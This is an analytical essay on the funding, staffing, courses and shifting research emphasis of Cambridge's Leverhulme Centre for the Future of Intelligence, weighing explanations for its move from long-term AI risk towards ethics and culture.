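The terms in 2015 may have been a little different, but these fit the way CFI worked, with professors from other departments in charge and postdocs doing much of the research. They also explain how the Trust's newest centres will each support 40 to 50 academics, the figure given in Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment 'shows confidence' in blue-sky research* (2025). Divided among 45 people, £1 million a year is about £22,000 each, which would not pay for half a postdoc, so most of those academics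 must have salaries from somewhere else.

The Leverhulme Trust did not supervise its centres closely. Grant holders report every year and again at the end of the grant, and the Trust grades the reports by comparing the results with the ambitions in the original bid. Its description of this process does not mention a mid-term review at which it might redirect a centre or stop paying. The Trust would have read about any move away from CFI's bid in the annual reports. There is no sign that it wanted the centre to change direction.

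### What £1 million a year buys

CFI had to share its grant among four universities. The grant was worth just over $15 million when the Future of Life Institute announced it, and Russell's group at Berkeley was to receive about $1.5 million, about a tenth of the total. If Oxford and Imperial each received the same share, which is only a guess, Cambridge kept about £700,000 a year.

To estimate roughly how many people the full £1 million could support, suppose a postdoc cost £45,000 in 2016, including pension and other employer's costs. British consumer prices have since risen by about 40%. The table shows the effect if the cost of a postdoc rose at the same rate while the grant stayed the same. It uses 12 postdocs because Cave was recruiting about that many when CFI opened.

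| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Cost of one postdoc | £45,000 | £63,000 |
| Most postdocs the grant could pay for | 22 | 15 |
| Cost of 12 postdocs | £540,000 | £756,000 |
| Left for everything else | £460,000 | £244,000 |

"Everything else" includes an executive director, administrators, conferences, travel and the replacement teaching. This part of the budget falls by almost half, although the grant is unchanged. University pay has generally risen more slowly than prices, so the actual fall was probably smaller. A careful manager might also have hired fewer people at first and saved money for later pay rises. Either way, CFI could not have kept up its early level of activity on Leverhulme money alone.

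The Trust has not raised its maximum grant to compensate. According to Research Professional News, it again offered up to £10 million over ten years in the fourth round. It offered the same sum for the five centres it announced in 2025.

### Whether the Leverhulme money has ended

Counted from the launch, the ten-year grant would end in October 2026. CFI was still active that summer, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced several new projects in June and July, including one called AI for Social Good. Other funders could have paid for this work, so it does not show whether the grant was still running.

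In September 2026 the University of Cambridge was asking donors and companies to support CFI. The appeal did not mention an end or an extension to the Leverhulme grant. It is weak evidence of a crisis, because universities routinely ask for money. Cambridge has a similar appeal for the whole institute, *The Institute for Technology and Humanity*.

The grant may have lasted slightly more than ten years from the launch. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected the research posts to begin about six months after the launch, and universities often ask funders for more time to spend the remaining money. The Trust also set aside up to £10 million to help grant holders with extra costs from the pandemic, but CFI may not have received any of it.

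A second full grant is less likely. Under the rules in C2D3's notice, a new Leverhulme centre should not duplicate the work of an existing university research centre on a similar scale, so a bid to continue CFI would have to explain how the new centre differed from the current one. The Trust has preferred to start new centres, and in 2021 it gave Cambridge one on life in the universe. As of December 2026, the main grant has therefore most likely ended or is about to end, perhaps with some money left to spend, but neither the Trust nor the university seems to have confirmed this publicly.

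The Trust's three other 2015 centres, for forensic science, materials and climate change, had the same ten-year limit, but researchers in those fields can more easily move to a science department that teaches undergraduates and has permanent posts. Cambridge had no department of AI ethics or existential risk for CFI's postdocs to join. To keep them, the university had to find other grants or create something like a department.

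### Later funders

CFI began attracting outside money well before 2026. The table lists the main grants and gifts to the centre or its joint projects. Dashes mark details missing from the announcements.

| Funder | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $229,960 | December 2018 – July 2021 | Global AI Narratives |
| DeepMind | – | Same project | Global AI Narratives |
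| Christina Gaw | – | September 2020 – September 2022 | Gender and technology |
| DARPA | – | 2021–2023 | Measuring what AI systems can do |
| Stiftung Mercator | Nearly €2 million | Awarded 2022 | Desirable Digitalisation |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | Dangers of different approaches to general AI (CSER) |
| Virgin Media O2 | – | Announced 2026 | Digital Wellbeing Observatory |

The list is probably incomplete, especially for research council grants and CSER-funded risk research. It also leaves out Open Philanthropy's much larger grant to Berkeley, which never passed through Cambridge.

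Most of these funders expanded the research on culture and ethics. The Templeton World Charity Foundation wanted Dihal's team to collect stories from regions that had received little attention, and asked for reports for policymakers and the media as well as academic papers. Christina Gaw, a private donor, paid for two postdocs, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth. They worked on a project that CFI ran with the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies, according to that centre's *Gender & Technology Research Project*.

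The largest grant came from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation. The total was €3.8 million, according to the University of Bonn's *Stiftung Mercator awards €3.8 Million to the Universities of Bonn and Cambridge* (2022), and CFI's share was just under half. The University of Cambridge listed what CFI would do with it:

- toolkits and training to help AI developers avoid discrimination
- research on human dignity in the "digital age"
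- Dihal's work on whose voices shape ideas of the future
- Mackereth's project on anti-Asian racism and AI
- Drage's research on recruitment software

Mackereth's project connects with CFI's oldest work on risk. Under the name McInerney, she later wrote *Yellow Techno-Peril*, about the supposed AI race between the United States and China, which had earlier worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. A grant for research on discrimination could therefore also pay for work on relations between the countries building the most powerful AI.

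Drage's career shows how a strand of research can survive on short grants. She began on the Gaw gift, then moved to the Mercator project, according to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Dr Eleanor Drage*, and by May 2026 was an assistant research professor and a programme co-director at CFI. She was also the CFI researcher the university quoted when it announced the Digital Wellbeing Observatory. Each grant gave her the results and contacts to win or join the next. Whittlestone might have sustained risk research in the same way, but left in 2021.

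The Observatory is CFI's newest large project. Its researchers will run national surveys over several years, hold workshops in rural, industrial and urban communities, and publish an annual report with recommendations for schools, health services and designers. The project studies how people live with today's AI, though long-running surveys could also reveal changes too slow to notice from one year to the next. The donor, Virgin Media O2, sells broadband and mobile contracts, so it has a commercial interest in what the public thinks about life online. The University of Cambridge's *Virgin Media O2 supports new Digital Wellbeing Observatory at Cambridge* does not explain what influence, if any, the company will have over the research.

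The two grants with known sums total about £1.8 million at the exchange rates of the time, less than a fifth of the Leverhulme grant and too little to have set the direction of the whole centre. But the Mercator money all went to one part of the centre's work. If CFI spread it over five years, it added more than £300,000 a year, about a third of the annual Leverhulme income.

### Degrees for professionals and for future researchers

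Teaching gave CFI a source of income that did not depend on winning grants. Its first course, the MSt in AI Ethics and Society, is a part-time master's degree for people who have jobs. The first students began in October 2021.

Cave promoted the course in a press release, saying that some of AI's dangers were "much more immediate than a robot revolt" and pointing to systems that worsen bias and injustice. Varsity, a student newspaper, quoted the release in *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*. Emphasizing immediate dangers made commercial sense, because a hospital manager or bank employee is more likely to need help with a biased program this year than with a superintelligent one, and an employer is more likely to pay for that help.

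Students come to Cambridge for four separate weeks over about a year and take the rest of the teaching online. They complete four modules and a 15,000-word dissertation. The University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI* advertises the course with a list of workplace problems, such as privacy, surveillance and algorithmic bias. The full syllabus is broader and draws on nearly every strand of CFI's research, including the comparison of human, animal and artificial intelligence, the relationship between near- and long-term challenges, literary studies, and methods of foresight.

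The university plans to admit about 65 students in September 2027 and usually has four applicants for each place. Mastersportal, a website that lists courses, gives fees of £26,136 for British students and £39,198 for international ones. It labels these as yearly, but they more likely cover the whole course, since the university quotes a single total.

On that cautious reading, 65 students would pay at least £1.7 million in total if all were British, and about £2.5 million if none were. If a new group starts every year, the course brings in that much each year, which is more than the Leverhulme grant did. CFI does not keep it all. Cambridge's department for adult education runs the course jointly, the university and its colleges have their own costs, and some students may have bursaries. The centre's share could still pay for several academics.

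The second course, the MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms, is a nine-month, full-time degree that CFI launched in 2023. Students write two essays and a dissertation, and many want to become researchers. British students pay £10,356, according to Whatuni's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms*. BHE Uni, an agent, lists a fee of £32,859 in its *MPhil Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms*, which is probably the overseas rate. At these rates, twenty overseas students would bring in about £657,000, compared with about £207,000 from twenty British students. Graduates can apply for CFI's PhD in AI and Society, according to the University of Cambridge.

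The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* also covers AI risk. The first of its three suggested routes, "AI Safety & Governance", covers the testing of advanced models and the danger that AI might improve very quickly. Students can expect to discuss whether AI could trigger an intelligence explosion, the possibility that Price and Tallinn started from in 2012. Another route covers justice and critical theory, and the syllabus also includes race, gender and colonial history.

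An earlier version of the course included modules on feminist and queer thought and on checking algorithms for bias, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)'s *Course Content*. That version may well have covered safety too, so the two descriptions do not prove that the balance changed. But CFI clearly thought in 2026 that safety would attract students. One graduate from the first year credited the course with helping him get a job at the British government's AI Safety Institute.

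### A new institute and new posts

On 21 November 2023 the university put CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) into the new Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER studies pandemics and volcanoes as well as AI. CHIA builds AI systems, such as software that helps people with severe disabilities type with their eyes.

The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, as CFI had from the start, but it was also meant to address risk. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Cave, the institute's first director, said that it would do research to "shepherd the coming technological revolutions away from disaster". He wanted people to think about the worst that AI could do before it happened, and to forecast what the technology might be like in five or ten years, so that governments would not regulate products already out of date.

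Money was also part of the plan. *Google to fund new AI research centre at University of Cambridge* (Hassan, 2023) reported that the university intended to offer more master's and PhD courses, and that Google had just agreed to become CHIA's first funding partner. An institute with its own degrees has a much better case for permanent posts than a research centre whose grant is about to end.

In 2025 six new assistant professors joined, two at each centre. Cambridge usually makes such posts permanent after a trial period, unlike postdocs. The Institute for Technology and Humanity described their subjects:

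| Centre | Academic | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | Dorian Peters | Ethical design |
| CFI | Lucius Caviola | Social science of AI and the psychology of moral decisions |
| CSER | Charlotte Hammer | Health security and infectious disease |
| CSER | Alexandru Marcoci | AI's effects on social and democratic institutions |
| CHIA | Ariel Goldstein | Cognitive science and AI |
| CHIA | Umang Bhatt | Trustworthy AI |

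None of the six descriptions is mainly about keeping control of very capable AI, even at CSER. This lends some support to the idea that permanent money favours other subjects, but six is a small sample, and a social scientist or an expert on trustworthy AI may also work on the dangers of advanced systems.

According to the advert for Peters's post, reposted by Jobijoba, the new professor would teach, mark and supervise on both master's courses, help to choose the students and contribute to new courses. The university also wanted someone able to win outside funding. In the same advert, it described CFI as a pioneer of research into "the ethics of AI since 2016". This description did not mention machines more intelligent than humans, which the founders had talked about when they announced the centre.

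Teaching has not given everyone a secure post. In May 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed Drage, Avin and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who works on AI evaluation, as assistant research professors. Cambridge posts with "research" in the title usually depend on grants, so both ethics and risk researchers could still lose their posts when a grant ended.

Universities also have to compete with companies for these people. Google DeepMind appointed Henry Shevlin, an associate director of CFI who works on machine consciousness, to a new role as "Philosopher" from May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*. The role includes preparing for AGI. Eight years earlier, DeepMind had helped pay for CFI's research on stories.

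### Adams and Cave

By May 2026 Rachel Adams had become CFI's executive director, while Cave stayed on as academic director and became co-director of the whole institute. Dividing the work made sense because Cave had more than one centre to look after. The centre had not split its leadership this way since 2021, when Price stepped down as academic director and Cave became sole director.

According to Globethics, Adams researches AI policy, colonial history, gender and human rights, and advises governments and international organisations. When she took the job, she said she wanted to help shape AI in the public interest and praised the centre's work on "societal impacts", according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. She did not mention long-term risk, but a short welcoming statement would not necessarily cover all her research plans.

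Adams's appointment is likely to help CFI raise money for research on inequality and on AI in poorer countries, since she already knows the people who fund and use such research. The centre's work on AI risk will not necessarily suffer. Ó hÉigeartaigh remained an associate director, and the African Union and the United Nations, where Adams has experience, will also have to deal with any dangers from more capable AI.

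### Did the end date push CFI away from long-term risk?

One argument is that fixed-term money pushed the centre toward AI ethics. A centre with ten years of funding has to find a replacement. Professionals will pay for a course on bias or privacy, companies want help with new laws, and foundations like practical tools, but few people will pay to learn about a disaster that may never happen. As the funding runs out, the centre would therefore hire people who can teach or win grants in the popular subjects, and the others would leave.

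Some of CFI's history fits this explanation. Outside money for its work on ethics and culture grew just as the first projects ended. The Gaw gift began in 2020, the MSt in 2021 and the Mercator project in 2022. The two assistant professors appointed in 2025 were also hired to teach, and their subjects suit both courses.

But the change began too early for the end of the grant to have caused it. CFI held its first workshop on AI narratives in May 2017, when it had more than nine years of Leverhulme money left, and it used that money to pay for the research. Cave and Dihal had written "The Whiteness of AI" by 2020. Shorter deadlines could still have contributed to the change. The first projects had a three-year plan and the postdocs had short contracts, so individual researchers had to think about their next job long before the directors had to plan for the end of the grant in 2026.

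Long-term risk also had rich supporters, which is a bigger difficulty for the idea that money explains the shift. Open Philanthropy gave Russell's group over $5.5 million in 2016. That grant, to one partner for one subject, was worth more than a third of CFI's entire founding grant and more than twice the Templeton and Mercator grants combined. Tallinn, Musk and the Future of Life Institute had also supported the field. If funding alone had set CFI's direction, the centre might have become more interested in superintelligence.

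Little of this money reached CFI, possibly because donors who cared about catastrophe had better places to send it. A donor who wanted technical research on value alignment could fund Berkeley. One who wanted to support work on extinction in Cambridge could fund CSER, which had the subject in its name. A foundation interested in gender, culture or discrimination had no such alternative, so CFI was the obvious choice. If so, short-term funding divided the subjects between the centres without making risk research harder to fund overall. The Future of Life Institute's grant to CSER, for a project within the joint programme, fits this explanation. CFI's researchers could benefit from the grant even though CFI didn't receive it.

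The idea that CFI left risk to CSER also fits the new posts, since the university advertised for ethical design at CFI and hired experts on "global risk and resilience" at CSER. It fits the MPhil less well, because CFI puts safety first among the routes it suggests to students. More likely, CFI kept some expertise in risk because it shared staff with CSER, and then found that students wanted to use it.

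Public announcements show which grants CFI won, but not which ones it applied for and lost, or never considered. If the directors asked several donors interested in AI risk for money between 2017 and 2022 and were refused, funding played a large part in the move away from it. If they hardly asked, they had probably already decided that CFI should do something else, and the grants came afterwards. Yearly budgets would also help, because the Leverhulme money was the one large sum the directors could move freely between subjects.

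## How far the centre's emphasis moved, and why

CFI's emphasis did move, but estimates of how far depend mostly on how one classifies about half of its original projects.

### Three dates compared

In the table below, a project or programme counts as long-term if its main purpose is to prepare for AI much more capable than today's. The rest go under present-day AI and politics, the nature of intelligence, or culture and justice, whichever fits best.

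For 2025–26, the programme data come from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the staff data come from the Institute for Technology and Humanity's list of May 2026. There seems to be no full public staff list for the earlier dates, so the 2016 column covers 12 people who led the centre, a spoke or a project, and the 2020 column covers three programme directors.

| | 2016 | About 2020 | 2025–26 |
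|---|---|---|---|
| **Mission** | Make the best of AI's opportunities | Probably the same | The same, but "ethics" is more prominent |
| **Research** | 9 projects | 4 programmes | 5 programmes |
| Long-term AI | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Present-day AI and politics | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Nature of intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Culture and justice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Staff** | 12 leaders | 3 directors | 20 academics |
| Philosophy | 6 | 0 | At least 1 |
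| Computing | 4 | 1 | At least 2 |
| Literature, gender and culture | 0 | 1 | At least 2 |
| Law, policy, design and social science | 1 | 1 | At least 5 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The centre's stated mission hardly changed. *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)*, a copy of the centre's website text from September 2017, has the same mission statement that CSaP was still using in 2025. But CSaP may have copied old text without checking it, as people often do. For example, in July 2026 Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)* still listed Oxford as a partner, more than two years after Oxford's FHI closed.

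The University of Cambridge says in its 2026 appeal to donors that the centre explores the "nature, ethics and impact" of AI. It lists 11 topics, including feminist AI, automated warfare and the natural environment, but not how to keep control of very capable machines. The university also left this topic out of its launch publicity, so the omission in 2026 is not evidence of a change.

The projects are harder to sort. Only value alignment and horizon-scanning were clearly long-term in 2016, but five others could also qualify:

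- autonomous weapons, because the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence described military demand as a strong incentive to develop high-level AI
- policy and responsible innovation, which started from the Puerto Rico letter
- politics and democracy, because Runciman asked how elected governments would manage a long transition to advanced AI
- agents and persons, which included the goals of machines that rewrite themselves
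- kinds of intelligence, because one aim was to predict general AI

Long-term work hardly changed as a share of the total on the strict count, going from two projects in nine (22%) to one programme in five (20%). If all the doubtful cases count, it fell from seven in nine (78%) to two in five (40%), because kinds of intelligence is the only doubtful case left. CFI mainly lost research that dealt with present-day and future AI together. Culture and justice, which had no project at the launch, became one of its main subjects.

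These percentages weight every project equally, although a programme contains several projects and some are much larger than others. Headcount would be a better measure, but the staff figures are the weakest part of the table. They compare leaders with ordinary researchers, and half the people on the 2026 list have job titles that don't show their discipline. The list also leaves out the partners at Berkeley and Imperial, which were still spokes in November 2025, according to the centre. Adding Russell and his counterparts at Imperial would make the centre look more technical.

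The staff figures show fairly clearly that CFI did not have to move far to become a humanities centre, since half of its leaders in 2016 were philosophers. The new arrivals were scholars of literature, gender and culture. Teaching had also grown a good deal by November 2025, when CFI listed five teaching fellows.

### Counting publications

The best available count of safety research covers 2016 to 2020. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel collected about 360 papers, books and reports on the safety of "transformative" AI from 17 organisations, including CFI. They included only work motivated by concern about such AI, and left out anything that would probably have been written anyway. These criteria should exclude most of CFI's work on race, gender and stories.

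They separated technical safety from "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. They split credit for each paper equally among the organisations that contributed to it, so a paper by CFI and CSER with 100 citations would give each centre 50.

A reviewer advising donors reported that CFI had the third-highest number of citations for meta safety, a high rank for a centre that was supposedly turning away from risk. However, a few popular papers could account for most of the citations, and Riedel and Deibel warned that citations are a poor measure of importance.

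Riedel and Deibel's data cannot show whether CFI's output was rising or falling. Technical safety papers from the 17 organisations dropped from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and the pair could not explain why. The pandemic may have delayed research, or they may not have found all the latest papers yet. They therefore decided not to compare each organisation's output over time.

The same reviewer also listed the papers by each organisation that seemed most relevant to AI safety. The 2019 list had three papers led by CFI researchers, one of which the reviewer labelled short-term. The 2020 list had eight, five of them labelled near-term. Since the reviewer was looking for safety research, a full list of CFI's papers would probably contain an even larger share of ethics.

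Eleven papers are too few to establish a trend, and the labels are debatable. One of the five near-term papers was about people who supervise automated systems. If the system is nearly always right, supervisors get used to approving its decisions and stop checking them. This already happens with ordinary software, but it would matter more with a very capable AI, whose rare mistakes could be disastrous and hard to spot, so someone else could reasonably have put the paper under long-term safety.

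### How outsiders described the centre

In 2019 and 2020 the reviewer described CFI, in almost identical words, as working mainly on near-term issues, with some long-term work. The 2020 description was therefore probably not a fresh assessment, but the 2019 one shows that a safety specialist already saw the centre this way three years after it opened.

The reviewer cared mainly about extinction, thought worries about unemployment were exaggerated, and regarded disputes about algorithmic bias as essentially political. Someone with these views might undervalue CFI's ethics research but still be right about how much of it there was.

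The reviewer also criticised Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that near-term and long-term concerns belong together. The two had counted unemployment and self-driving cars among the long-term issues, then pointed out how much these had in common with near-term ones. The reviewer replied that these are themselves near-term issues, so one can infer little about extinction from the overlap. The criticism is fair on this point, but it doesn't affect Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's other point, about the lasting effects of today's policies. The reviewer suggested, more kindly, that the pair were trying to make the two camps into allies rather than to prove that they already were.

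Reference works also classify the centre differently. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* mentions the founding of CFI, alongside that of OpenAI, as a sign that AI safety was becoming mainstream in 2015. Mapping the Arts and Humanities, which two British public research funders commissioned, lists CFI as part of the country's arts and humanities infrastructure and tags it "Art". But its entry also discusses CFI's research on language models and machine learning, and repeats the old passage about machines becoming more intelligent than humans.

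Scholars of AI ethics have mostly judged individual papers rather than the centre. Shelley Park, for instance, criticised Cave and Dihal as fellow scholars in the field, and did not ask whether a centre for the future of intelligence should be studying robots' skin colour.

CFI's leaders do not seem to have described any of this as a change of direction. In his early account, Price grouped the centre's ten projects by method. Some were strongly technical, some were mainly in the social sciences and humanities, and some fell between science and philosophy. In those terms, adding a project on stories made the centre more interdisciplinary. The balance between present and future risks was a separate matter, which he did not discuss.

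### The directors' own interests

Cave's interests best explain CFI's choice of new subjects. Many centres took up AI ethics, but few made stories about robots a main line of research. CFI held its first workshop on such stories within a year of Cave's appointment, and his studies of how people had used the idea of intelligence led directly to the work on race and empire. A director with a background in law or economics would probably have expanded the centre in a different direction.

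Cave's interests do not explain why the long-term work did not also grow. Price was still academic director when CFI regrouped its projects, and Cave had written about the dangers of an AI race. There is no sign that Cave wanted less research on risk. He may have spent his time on what he knew best and attracted colleagues and students who shared his interests.

Rachel Adams's appointment is a test of whether the director's interests matter this much. If they do, CFI should be doing noticeably more research on global inequality and African AI policy by about 2028, including in programmes she does not run. If the balance stays the same, the staff and funders probably have more influence than the director.

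### A division of labour with CSER

Ó hÉigeartaigh announced from the start that CFI would be broader than CSER, while working closely with it. The two centres could therefore have divided the subject, with CSER studying catastrophe and CFI studying everything else. In that case, CFI's risk researchers would have moved to CSER or worked there jointly, and CSER would have stayed out of everyday AI ethics.

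The joint programme on long-term risk fits the first half of this prediction, but the second half matches events less well. In 2019 CSER claimed that its advice had helped to influence the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, which mostly covered issues such as discrimination. CFI still teaches AI safety to its master's students.

CSER was also too small to take over the whole subject. One outside estimate put its 2017 spending at about £750,000, with a little less than half, perhaps £350,000, going to AI. It needed new grants to survive beyond 2019. If people at CFI assumed that CSER was handling catastrophic risk, they were relying on a few people with temporary funding.

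The two centres may never have agreed to divide the work between them. Suppose a new postdoc in 2018 could study either superintelligence or bias. With CSER in the same building and nobody nearby working on bias, bias would have seemed the more useful choice. If several postdocs reasoned this way, CFI would have moved towards ethics without any decision by its directors. This is plausible, but confirming it would require interviews with the postdocs.

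### The growth of AI ethics

Interest in AI ethics grew quickly from about 2018. A new conference on AI, ethics and society met that year, and the European Union published AI ethics guidelines in 2019. Researchers had more places to publish, and governments and companies wanted their advice. Even Whittlestone, who became one of CFI's main researchers on long-term risk, co-wrote a 2019 paper on the principles that organisations were adopting for AI. It argued that values such as fairness often conflict with others, so a list of principles helps little until someone decides what to do when they conflict.

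This growth probably made CFI's ethics research larger and better known, but cannot have started it. Weller's project on trust and transparency was part of the original plan, and the research on stories began in 2017. AI safety was also growing in these years, so the growth of AI ethics does not by itself explain why CFI expanded its ethics research more than its safety research.

Russell's centre at Berkeley opened in the same year as CFI and operated during the same boom in AI ethics, yet in 2021 its researchers were still concentrating on technical work such as value alignment. The obvious difference from CFI is that computer scientists ran the Berkeley centre, with a large grant for such work. The boom seems to have changed a centre much more if its staff could already contribute to AI ethics, as CFI's many philosophers could.

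### Researchers who left

Another possibility is that AI companies and governments hired the safety researchers away, as happened in the wider field. In 2021 FHI's AI governance group left Oxford and became independent, partly so that its head could join DeepMind. CFI's university partnership, which included Oxford, was therefore losing whole groups as well as individual researchers.

Staff departures came too late to be the main cause of the shift at CFI. The donors' reviewer had already described the centre's focus as mainly near-term in 2019, and Whittlestone did not leave until 2021. Departures explain more of the later drop in papers on foresight from the programme on long-term risk.

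The destinations do not fit very well either. Whittlestone and Maas went to think tanks and Snyder-Beattie to a funder. Stix did go to OpenAI, and DeepMind hired Shevlin in 2026, but Shevlin had worked mainly on machine minds rather than on risk. The centre's jobs page mentions former staff who went to the universities of Toronto, Glasgow and Oxford and to the London School of Economics. They may not be a representative sample, since a university would naturally advertise academic careers to applicants.

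Ethics researchers also left, including Dihal, who ran much of the work on stories before moving to Imperial. Departures change a centre's balance only if it replaces one kind of researcher more readily than the other. CFI's two new permanent posts in 2025 went to an expert on ethical design and a social scientist, which suggests that replacement mattered more than departures. But CFI may have tried to hire a specialist in AI risk and lost the person to a company that paid several times as much. A list of applicants and any offers they refused would show whether this happened.

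### Whether the centre simply did what it promised

The shift may need little explanation if the founders always meant CFI to cover the whole subject, as the university's announcements suggested. On this reading, value alignment got the most attention in 2015 because it was the most exciting part of the plan, and the rest became visible once CFI had hired people to work on it.

The idea that CFI simply carried out its plan explains the growth of AI ethics well, but it does not easily explain why some projects ended. Under that plan, most of the promised subjects should have survived in some form, but four of the nine original projects, including value alignment, had no obvious successor at CFI. The centre also added subjects it had not promised, such as gender and robots in fiction.

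The loss of four projects does not mean that the centre turned against risk research in particular, since only one of them was clearly about very capable AI. Another, on science and value, was among the closest to the critical research that came later. A centre with a three-year plan is also free to end projects when the plan runs out. Researchers may have answered some of the projects' questions, or found that they could not.

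The best evidence would be the full application to the Leverhulme Trust, especially the budget. Suppose CFI had four research posts for advanced AI in 2020. If the application set aside four of 12 posts for that work, the centre kept its promise and only its reputation changed. If it set aside eight, the emphasis clearly moved. Press releases are not enough to tell which happened, because the same announcement could have accompanied either budget.

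The centre's annual reports to the Trust would show whether its leaders thought they were departing from the plan. Records of the regrouping around 2020 would be even more useful, because they could show whether the centre chose the change or drifted into it. The directors may have discussed a successor to the value alignment project and decided against it, or nobody may have raised the question because the work was happening in Oxford and Berkeley anyway.
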